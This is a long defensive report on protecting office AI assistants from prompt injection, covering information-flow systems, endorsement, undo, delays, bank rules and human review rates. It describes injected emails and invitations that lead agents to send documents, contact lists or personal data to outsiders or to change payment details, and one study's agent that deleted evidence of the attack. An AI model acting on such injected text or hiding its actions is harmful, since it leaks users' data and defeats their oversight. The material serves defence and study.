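Suppose the planning model has read the stranger's invitation and then tries to send the stranger the document. The first policy blocks this because the stranger's text was in the context, and the second because the stranger isn't a permitted reader. Permitted flow alone wouldn't stop injected instructions from working, but it would limit the damage, since the document could go only to people already allowed to read it.

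If the planning model read the supplier's email directly, its context would become untrusted and the first policy would block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted text with placeholders, so the planning model can request the update without having read the email. Whether the update goes ahead depends on the policy for account numbers. Costa and colleagues allow the body of a message to be untrusted but not its recipient. An account number should follow the rule for recipients because it determines where the money goes.

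Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. With FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded when it only hid untrusted text, and none did when it also enforced the policies. These results depend on correct labels. The researchers suggest that authenticated sender addresses could count as trusted. That is reasonable for the address, but authentication doesn't show that the body of the email is safe, especially if criminals control the account.

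### One endorsement or ten approvals

Placeholders work well when the office manager's request already specifies what to do. A to-do list is harder to handle because the assistant's actions depend on its contents. FIDES can have the isolated model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and pass the "yes" or "no" to the planning model. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but can't put new instructions in it. Narrow questions may not be enough for a list of ten different jobs.

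PRUDENTIA, the agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), builds on FIDES and can also ask its user to endorse an item, which changes the item's label from untrusted to trusted. In the paper's example, a harmless email contains a ten-item to-do list, and each item needs a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten actions after that one decision, whereas if it reads the list without endorsement, she has to approve each action.

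That decision matters more than any of the ten approvals would. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, treats endorsement as the one operation that relaxes its protection against untrusted data, and also offers two restricted versions. In PRUDENTIA, a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. An endorsed list makes the context trusted, so it can also lead the agent to send data to people who aren't permitted readers. If the eighth item is an instruction to send the staff contact list to an unfamiliar address, one careless endorsement is enough to let the agent send it.

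Before endorsing an item, the office manager should therefore check that:

- she has read all the text that the planning model will receive, including anything her email program hides;
- she knows who wrote each part;
- she wants every action on the list, and has the authority to order it;
- a source outside the item confirms any fact that an action depends on;
- the endorsement covers only this version of the item and this task.

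The fourth check follows what Seip and colleagues call robust endorsement, the principle that the item must not be able to influence the check. This rules out asking a second model whether an email seems genuine, because the email could contain arguments that it is. Their software first works out an expected answer from trusted sources, then compares the item with it. For the supplier's email, the only account number on file is the old one, so the comparison fails and a person has to decide. The last check reflects *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), which limits trust in outside content to the scope the user delegated.

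If the list includes a change of bank details, she should remove that item or keep a separate check on it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screen to future work, but they expect that showing labels and origins would help people decide.

### Counting the interruptions

Policies block some legitimate work. In the 2025 tests, the unprotected agent completed 75 percent of the office tasks, and FIDES with its policies completed 59 percent. On the banking tasks, the rates were 98.8 and 52.5 percent. The policies were meant to block many of the banking tasks that failed, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

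Kolluri and colleagues consider this comparison unfair. It allows the protected agent no help from a person, but ignores the approvals that a careful firm would require from the unprotected one. They propose two measures that count the help, which they call human-in-the-loop (HITL) interventions. Let *n* be the number of tasks and *v* the number of interventions in a task:

- **HITL load** = the sum of *v* over all tasks the agent completes.
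- **TCR@k** (task completion rate with at most *k* interventions) = the number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*, divided by *n*.

Here is a made-up set of three tasks:

| | Approving each action | Endorsing the list |
|---|---|---|
| List this week's meetings | Completed, *v* = 0 | Completed, *v* = 0 |
| Carry out a ten-item list from an email | Completed, *v* = 10 | Completed, *v* = 1 |
| Rebook a supplier's visit | Failed, *v* = 4 | Failed, *v* = 4 |
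| **HITL load** | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **TCR@0** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **TCR@1** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **TCR@10** | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The load doesn't include the four requests from the failed task, although the office manager would have had to deal with them. Kolluri and colleagues leave them out because a real user would probably have refused some of them and stopped the task. An agent can therefore get a low load partly by failing the tasks that need the most help, so the load only makes sense alongside the completion rate.

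The results, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, come from the AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The basic agent in the table needs approval for every consequential action, while the other two need it only when an action would break a policy.

| Model | HITL load: basic agent | HITL load: FIDES | HITL load: PRUDENTIA | Tasks completed: FIDES | Tasks completed: PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
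| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 78.9% | 80.0% |

PRUDENTIA's headline result, up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, comes from o4-mini. With GPT-5, the newest model tested, the reduction was more than fivefold, and PRUDENTIA finished 72.7 percent of the tasks without help, compared with 57.1 percent for FIDES. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many interventions as FIDES but also completed more tasks. Endorsement explains only part of these results. PRUDENTIA also gives the planning model the applicable policies and requires it to justify opening a placeholder, so a more capable model can plan around the restrictions.

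With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost roughly twice as much to run as FIDES, at four to six cents a task. In a separate test on simulated websites, it stopped every attack without any interventions, but the tasks only involved commenting on a post or upvoting it, and neither requires planning based on what strangers wrote.

These measures count interruptions but don't assess how well people handle them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one. Their strongest result for an office is that far fewer requests would reach the office manager, giving her more time for each.

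### False statements in summaries

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES can tell whether an email is true. Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The isolated model reads the supplier's email and accurately reports its claim that the supplier has changed banks, along with the new account number. If the claim is false and she updates the record herself, the fraud has succeeded even though no tool call broke a policy.

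An attacker can also distort the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that instructs the isolated model to produce an empty one. They say a firm can adopt a stricter policy that also requires the contents of an outgoing message to be trusted. That would stop the assistant from forwarding a distorted summary to a colleague, but also from forwarding accurate summaries of outside mail. The user would still see the distorted version, because FIDES normally treats an answer to the user as harmless.

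*Trident* (2026), a November design that uses three models, has the same limit. The paper states that the design doesn't judge whether content is true or stop attacks that involve no tool call, such as a misleading summary. The most useful precaution is probably to show the source beside every claim. A user who reads "The supplier's email says its account number has changed" is more likely to phone the supplier to check than one who reads "The supplier's account number has changed."

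### Tasks that depend on the message

Some user requests require the agent to work out what to do from the content of a message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 works on defenses and found that the defenses in 34 of them couldn't handle such tasks, because they let the agent follow only the user's own instructions.

*Trident* describes a case similar to the supplier's email. A user asks an assistant to handle a caterer's invoice and the requests that came with it. Before any model reads the email, a separate model that sees only trusted information sets limits for the task, using an administrator's rules. The assistant may make one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the firm's vendor records. If the email gives new bank details, the software refuses to pay the new account and doesn't ask the user about it. If the caterer really has changed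 banks, though, the assistant may pay the old account until someone corrects the record.

*Trident* also limits how far answers to narrow questions can affect the plan. Saying whether an email contains an invoice takes one bit of information, and saying which of three vendors sent it takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A sender who controlled both answers could choose among at most 2 × 3 = 6 outcomes. The median run on the main benchmark used far more, 19 to 26 bits for such answers, and 19 bits allow more than half a million combinations. Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can be enough to steer an agent down a harmful path. The limit is mathematically proven but loose, and *Trident* credits its test results to hidden text, policies and user review instead.

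Those tests used 45 tasks, and in 43 of them outside content determined part of the plan. With the older models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL completed 7.4 and 8.9 percent of the tasks when there was no attack, and FIDES without approvals completed 4.4 and 3.0 percent. The tests somewhat disadvantaged CaMeL, because a refusal ended the run, whereas CaMeL is meant to be able to ask the user. FIDES did much better with approvals, completing 36.6 and 75.2 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 54.2 and 64.4 percent for *Trident*. But by the time FIDES asked for approval, its planning model had usually read untrusted text, so the user's review was the only protection left.

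No attack on these tasks succeeded against *Trident* when the simulated user refused every approval request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, up to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to between 13.9 and 27.8 percent for the three tasks that essentially told the assistant to do what an email says, where the attacker's instruction looks just like the ones the user asked the assistant to follow. Labeling cannot determine whether to follow such an instruction, and *Trident* leaves that decision to the user.

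Newer models lose less from these restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. An office manager might accept that loss when agents handle supplier payments, but not when they arrange meetings.

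They also found that labels can disappear when one agent hands work to another. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL separately. The first included text from a database in an instruction it passed on. The last treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that keeps their labels. Many office assistants pass calendar or email work to specialized agents, so a buyer told that a product uses model quarantine should ask whether it keeps the labels when agents pass work to each other.

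## Deferring actions through drafts, delays and undo

A deferred action is one that the assistant prepares now for software to carry out later, or one that takes effect immediately but can be undone for a time. Deferral interrupts the office manager less than an approval gate does, because the assistant can continue other work and she can review its proposals when she has time. The risk is that she never reviews them, so she needs to know what happens if she doesn't.

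### If the office manager does nothing

Deferral takes four common forms, and her silence has a different effect in each.

| Form | Example | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant leaves a reply to the stranger in her drafts folder | The stranger receives nothing |
| Delay with a veto | The reply goes out at five o'clock unless she cancels it | The stranger receives the reply |
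| Undoable action | The assistant moves forty newsletters to the trash | The newsletters stay there until the trash empties, then vanish |
| Batch review | The assistant saves the day's proposals for her to decide at four o'clock | Unanswered proposals either wait or go ahead, depending on the product |

A user who sends a draft approves that message as she saw it, but if a veto window runs out without an objection, she hasn't approved anything in particular. The assistant's permission has to come from an earlier decision, such as telling it to confirm meetings with regular clients unless she objects. A veto window can therefore catch mistakes in work she has already delegated, but it can't supply missing permission. If she doesn't respond to a message about a new account number, for example, she may not have seen it.

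If a reviewer doesn't respond to a batch of actions, the silence should count as a refusal, as it does with a sound approval gate. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling agents, applies this rule when a held action reaches its time limit. Both that design and *Faramesh* (2026) recheck an action after a person approves it, in case permissions changed during the wait.

### Which office actions she can take back

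In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

| Action | What she can recover | What she may not recover | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving mail to trash | The message, until the trash empties | Its place in the inbox | Undo |
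| Permanently deleting mail | Nothing, unless a copy exists | The message | Approval first |
| Accepting an invitation | The free time in her calendar | The organizer's knowledge that she accepted | Veto window for people she knows, draft for strangers |
| Changing access to a file | The old sharing settings | Whatever people read or copied in the meantime | Approval first for outsiders |
| Sending a message | Sometimes the delivered copy | What the recipient has read | Draft, or a veto window for routine replies |
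| Paying | Perhaps the money, if the banks can help | Control over whether it comes back | Approval first |

Even in the easiest case, undo can be incomplete. In the tests in *AuthorityLens* (2026), an agent can restore a message from the trash with its text and labels intact but not return it to the inbox, where the user would expect to find it.

Accepting an invitation is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi rate an action by whether the user can restore what it changed, and don't count an incidental notification against it. By that rule, accepting is easy to reverse. A reviewer who counted the notification might rate accepting as less reversible. That seems right for a stranger's invitation, because the stranger learns from the acceptance that someone answers at that address.

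File sharing is the clearest example of an undo that can look complete and still fail. Suppose the assistant shares a document with the stranger at 10:00 and the office manager withdraws access at 10:10. She has restored the original sharing settings without anyone's help, but the stranger may have read or copied the document in those ten minutes. Withdrawing access only prevents further reading, and a backup doesn't help because she never lost the document. If a reliable access log shows that nobody opened the file, she probably acted in time. Otherwise, she should treat the contents as disclosed.

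A deletion can destroy the information needed to undo it, so *CoAgent* (2026) has each tool save whatever it will need for a reversal before it acts. It treats external email and payments as irreversible and holds them back until other agents' conflicting work is settled.

Restoring the old version can also erase later work. If the assistant edits the shared to-do list and her deputy then adds an entry, going back to the earlier copy erases the deputy's entry too. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with small text files, restoring the whole file lost the later work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

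In a draft rating of 536 agent tools on a five-level reversibility scale, 203 tools did more than read. Of those, 115 were in the least reversible class, which includes any tool that delivers content to outsiders. The ratings aren't final, but they suggest that undo can't be the main safeguard for an agent that writes to people.

Sorting actions by reversibility also doesn't save many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs by agents on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A simple rule that distinguished reading from writing would have triggered 1,895 approval requests, and their reversibility rule 1,904. Saving a copy before certain file edits, so that those edits no longer needed approval, removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from runs that contained an attack.

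### How reversibility affects people's decisions

People who use agents at work take recoverability into account. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. For deleting files, 69.2 percent were less willing and 23.4 percent said they would never allow it. One interviewee asked the agent to justify deletions, preferred to do them himself if the reason was good, and kept backups in case of mistakes.

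The survey covered deletion in general and didn't compare deletions that people could undo with ones they couldn't, so it doesn't show how much reversibility changed their answers. The participants were also volunteers describing their own habits, and they mostly worked with code, which commonly has a version history. An office manager's mailbox may have no such history.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt show whether and how the user can reverse the action. This would help most when two actions look alike. For example, "Delete 40 messages" could mean moving them to the trash or destroying them. Adding "you can restore these until 4 January" makes clear that they are going to the trash. The mail system, not the assistant, should supply the date.

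### What a delay is worth

A simple model helps in deciding how long to wait. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *F(T)* the chance that someone notices the problem within a delay of *T* and stops it. The expected harm that remains is:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *F(T)*)

Waiting also costs something. If each day of delay costs *c*, the total expected cost is:

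*p* × *L* × (1 − *F(T)*) + *c* × *T*

This example applies made-up figures to the supplier's email about new bank details. One in twenty such emails is fraudulent, so *p* is 0.05. The next payment is £20,000, and the firm would recover none of it if the email were fraudulent. Each day's delay costs £10 in reminders and annoyance. Before any checking, the expected harm is 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,000.

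| Arrangement | *F(T)* | Remaining harm | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| One day, nobody assigned to check | 0.10 | £900 | £10 | £910 |
| Four days, nobody assigned to check | 0.25 | £750 | £40 | £790 |
| One day, someone phones the supplier | 0.95 | £50 | £10 | £60 |
| Four days, someone phones the supplier | 0.97 | £30 | £40 | £70 |

The phone call matters far more than the length of the delay. Once someone is assigned to call, three extra days of delay reduce expected harm by £20 but cost £30. The few minutes on the phone would add a little cost, but not enough to change the result.

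These conclusions depend on the assumptions, and *p* is the hardest to estimate. If only one email in 200 were fraudulent, the expected harm with no delay would be £100. A four-day delay with nobody checking would then cost £115, more than not waiting at all, while a one-day delay with a phone call would cost £15.

With a draft, nothing happens until she acts, so the risk depends on how likely she is to approve a fraudulent change when she sees it, rather than on the time limit. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the best screen approved about 24 percent of harmful requests. At that rate, about £240 of the £1,000 would remain, so the phone call is still needed.

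As with the log read the next morning, the call has to happen before the money leaves, so its deadline is the next payment run.

### Undo and recall in email

Email programs give users very little time to take back a message. Gmail allows five seconds by default, which users can extend to 10, 20 or 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Gmail holds the message during that time and sends it if the user doesn't click "Undo" (University of Alaska, *Undo Send in Gmail*).

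Thirty seconds may be enough for someone who has just clicked "Send" and spots a wrong name. It is almost no help when an assistant sends a message at two in the morning, when *F(T)* is close to zero. The university also warns that people who use other mail programs may not have the option, so the office manager shouldn't assume that her assistant's messages get the thirty-second window.

Recall is different because it tries to delete a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reported an average success rate above 90 percent for its new system, against 40 percent for the old one (Microsoft elsewhere put the old figure at about 50 percent). The rate rose partly because the new system can delete messages that recipients have already read, so a successful recall doesn't mean that nobody saw the message. The new system also can't remove copies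 that recipients have forwarded by hand, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*.

For years, message recall in Exchange Online worked only within one organization. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) reported that Microsoft would start extending it to other organizations in mid-August 2026. Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust* explains that the recipient's organization must first add the sender's to a list of approved partners. A regular supplier might do that, but a stranger asking for a document won't have done it, so messages to strangers should start as drafts.

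### How UK banks may delay a suspicious payment

British law gives banks a much longer window and attaches duties to it. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, let a bank hold a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the first business day after it receives the order, and can hold the payment until the end of the fourth at most.

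By the end of that next business day, the bank must normally also tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do. It must cover any charges and interest the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes through.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that a bank may delay a payment only to contact the payer or others who can help establish whether to pay. Once the bank establishes that it should pay, it must do so without waiting for the fourth day. The FCA also says that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, which limits how many honest payments banks delay.

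An office could copy most of this for its own deferred actions. It would hold an action only when there is a stated reason to doubt it, name the person who must make the call, and release the action as soon as the call resolves the doubt.

Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud the delays prevent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) studied scams in which criminals trick people into making a payment themselves. The monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But this fall is poor evidence for delays, because another rule, which requires banks to reimburse many victims, took effect in the same month, and Frontier Economics excluded the delay law from its evaluation.

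The office manager shouldn't count on the bank for protection. If the assistant has changed the supplier's record, the firm will order the payment in the usual amount and on the usual day, and the bank may have little reason to suspect fraud. Businesses larger than a micro-enterprise can agree with their bank that the delay rule won't apply to them, so she should check whether her firm has. The reimbursement rule covers individuals, micro-enterprises and eligible charities, up to £85,000 per claim, so a larger firm should set *L* at the full payment.

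### Staged execution and rollback for agents

*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having a person judge the result instead of each step. The person could undo the action where possible, and the system would limit the damage where it was not. For a mail service without an adequate undo, the paper suggested that the software save its own copy of an email before deleting it.

Later systems borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all take effect or none do. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of these systems. SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a list of what the agent has done so that a separate undo agent can reverse it. A compensating action makes up for a change without erasing it, as when someone emails an apology and a correction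 after sending the wrong price list.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context as well as the files it changed. If the stranger's invitation has misled the assistant and someone restores only the calendar, the invitation stays in the model's context and the assistant may make the same mistake again. But *AgentRewind* also carries forward information from earlier attempts, which could bring back some of the stranger's influence. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut back an agent's context, but the agent's effects on the world are only partly reversible.

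For an inbox, holding outgoing actions until the whole task has been checked is more useful than trying to roll them back, because nobody can undo a message that a stranger has read. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this. The agent's file changes go into a temporary copy, and its messages go into an outbox. At the end, the software examines the complete chain of steps and either releases everything that it allows or discards the changes and blocks the messages.

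In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, and the software can detect the problem only if it can trace the message back to the log.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks in areas including office work, customer support and coding. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time and detected five more only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. When people approved every request, tasks took 22.7 percent longer, including the wait for approval, and performance on two sets of ordinary tasks did not decline.

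The perfect score deserves some caution, because Chen and colleagues built their own risky tasks around five kinds of harm their system could check for. The system also covers only actions that pass through it and that it can observe, and it can't replace the phone call to the supplier.

### Where deferral breaks down

A delay or undo window helps only if someone checks the action during it. Making the window longer may not help, because victims of payment scams can take a long time to realize they were scammed. This lag affects national statistics. Frontier Economics dated scams by when they occurred and found a fall, while UK Finance, the banking trade association, dated them by when banks closed the claims and found a 19 percent rise in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the difference largely to investment scams that victims reported long afterward.

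For an inbox, the simplest remedy is to start the veto window when the office manager opens the notice and to count only working hours. Until she opens it, the action should remain a draft. She may still open the notice without checking the action, so a veto window suits only actions where she could tolerate a mistake.

Delays also make urgent work late. A review at four is useless if a client needs an answer by three. The assistant should show the deadline beside each proposal, let her release it early, and pass it to a deputy she has named if she doesn't respond. If neither of them answers, a late reply is usually easier to repair than a wrong payment. The law on bank delays has the same weakness, since it compensates payers for charges and interest but not for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

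Urgency also weakens the review. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that he is "not going to read anything" when he has three hours to deliver. In their survey, 42.1 percent of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Reviewers may also be tempted to accept a whole batch at once. Waghmare and Sufi report an example from their own work. To check their ratings of agent tools, one of them reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. For 139 of these, he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, one classed a browser tool as read-only because it overlooked an option for naming an output file. Waghmare and Sufi left the approved ratings unchanged but don't count them as independent agreement.

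This example involves only one reviewer, who was rating tools rather than approving office payments, but an office worker may well treat a list of forty sensible proposals the same way. The office manager can limit batch approval to actions that are easy to reverse, such as filing newsletters, and have the software present new bank details and messages to strangers one at a time. Leaving out the "approve all" button also helps, as does grouping similar items so that a request to share the staff contact list doesn't sit between two meeting confirmations.

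## How well people review, given fatigue, rare events and automation bias

Approval gates, release queues, endorsements and veto windows all depend on a person to review something and decide whether to allow it. How well they protect depends largely on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses. Most recent measurements of this rate are low. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, participants caught about one dangerous request in seven.

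### Why a reviewer might miss the supplier's email

Suppose the office manager approves the false bank details. She may have stopped reading requests by the sixtieth of the day. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many requests. She may also have missed the fraud because she had never seen one before, as people find it harder to spot things that almost never occur. Or she may have trusted the assistant because it had been right for months, which is automation bias.

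The remedy for poor review depends on its cause. Fewer prompts would help a tired reviewer, but may do little for one who trusts the assistant too much. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter has to vary one factor and keep the rest the same.

| Cause | What to vary | What to keep the same | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | How many requests she has already answered | The share that are harmful, and the assistant's record | Her catch rate falls during a session and recovers after a break |
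| Rarity | The share of requests that are harmful | The number of requests | She catches a smaller share when harm is rarer, even early on |
| Automation bias | What the assistant recommends | The item she is judging | She approves something she would have refused on her own |

In ordinary use, every safe request tires the reviewer a little, makes harm seem rarer and gives them another reason to trust the assistant.

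Review sometimes fails because the approval prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information they needed to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever the script contains, so even a fresh and suspicious reviewer could approve it.

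A change in the catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who refuses more of everything will catch more harm without judging any better. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. If *H* is the share of harmful requests she refuses and *F* is the share of legitimate requests she refuses, her ability to tell them apart is:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones at all.

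In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people using one interface rejected 43.8 percent of an AI system's wrong advice and 32.2 percent of its correct advice. With a richer interface, they rejected 35.4 and 22.6 percent. They were more willing to follow the advice, but *d′*, which measures how well they told wrong advice from correct advice, rose only from about 0.3 to 0.4. By the same calculation, *d′* rose more in Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the best screen.

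### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment comparing people with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make this reviewer the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

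The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. The automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did little to make up for the automated reviewer's mistakes. Of the 116 commands it allowed, they stopped six.

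Their catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't isolate it. Each session had only one dangerous command, so a tester who reached it after 50 prompts had also seen 50 safe commands and had more reason to think that harm was rare and the agent reliable. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the dangerous command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

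The testers' early miss rate is more worrying than their later decline. They missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire, so even without fatigue they might have caught fewer than one in five.

The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But each tester was certain to see a dangerous command within one session, and most office workers would see them far less often. The experiment also measured how people typically review, and a careful reviewer could do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

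### What a 97 percent approval rate can tell you

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many click through by reflex. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. The rate may have risen because users became more careless, or equally because the agent made fewer bad requests.

A high approval rate is what a careful reviewer would produce if nearly all the requests were safe, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of them probably are. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *C* the reviewer's catch rate and *F* the share of legitimate requests she refuses. Then:

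approval rate = *h* × (1 − *C*) + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *F*)

When harmful requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate barely depends on how many of them she catches. Suppose that one request in 200 is harmful and that she refuses 3 percent of the legitimate ones, perhaps because she has changed her mind about the task. She approves 96.5 percent of all requests if she catches every harmful one and 97.0 percent if she catches none.

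*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on AI advice. Following the advice is usually rational, so doing so doesn't show that people have stopped thinking. To find out whether they have, researchers need cases where the advice is wrong. Similarly, a firm that wants to measure what share of harmful requests its reviewers catch needs requests it already knows are harmful.

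The figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which makes it hard to argue that they say yes to everything. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes what the user will get, so users have a reason to read it and can probably understand it. But they may reject a plan because they would like a different approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous one. An office manager might reject a plan for reorganizing her files because she dislikes the folder names, and miss a step that shares one of the folders with a stranger.

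Users' settings are clearer evidence that people want fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to allow some shell commands, and most of those rules allowed nearly any command in practice.

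Some of these people may have weighed the risk and accepted it. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. So an assistant shouldn't treat twenty quick approvals as evidence that the office manager wants it to stop asking.

### Few people noticed a compromised assistant

An approval prompt at least shows the reviewer that there is something to decide. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice a problem while working with an agent on an ordinary task. The participants were 303 adults recruited online, most of them well educated and frequent users of AI. Each was given three of nine simulated tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and dealing with email. Every task contained an attack that worked through the agent. In the email task, an incoming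 message led the agent to send personal details from other emails to an outsider, then delete both the message and its own reply.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The paper's two best-known figures come from the group that saw only a disclaimer at the start. People in that group answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6 percent of cases, and in 2.7 percent they also described the attack correctly.

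The paper presents these as shares of participants, but they are almost certainly shares of completed tasks. Across all groups, people noticed something in 14.1 percent of cases, yet 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed at least one attack. Both figures make sense if each person had three chances. The paper's text also describes three groups of about 100, while its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall 14.1 percent rate fits the group sizes in the tables.

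Each group saw a different warning, and the paper also compares people with advanced technical expertise with everyone else.

| Warning | Noticed something, all | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts and needs acknowledgment | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

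Li, Dai and colleagues call the professionals' results an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrated on the quality of the agent's work and took its honesty for granted. That may be right, but the gap in the first row is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that technical expertise didn't help. Confidence didn't help either, as people who felt sure they could spot problems with AI did so in 8.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.9 percent for the less confident.

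The interrupting alert raised the rate of correct descriptions of the attack from 2.7 to 17.2 percent. But it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and the researchers had planted the attacks. In an office, a detector would first have to recognize the suspicious output, and the alert would not help with attacks the detector missed.

The alert was also much less useful for email than for some other tasks. It raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8 to 50 percent when the agent was searching the web, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent when it was handling mail. If the group sizes in the tables are correct, about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15 percent would be three people. Li, Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a search result is easier to check than an email. The assistant had also deleted much of the evidence,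 so even a diligent user might have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, that user would have needed a record that the assistant couldn't alter.

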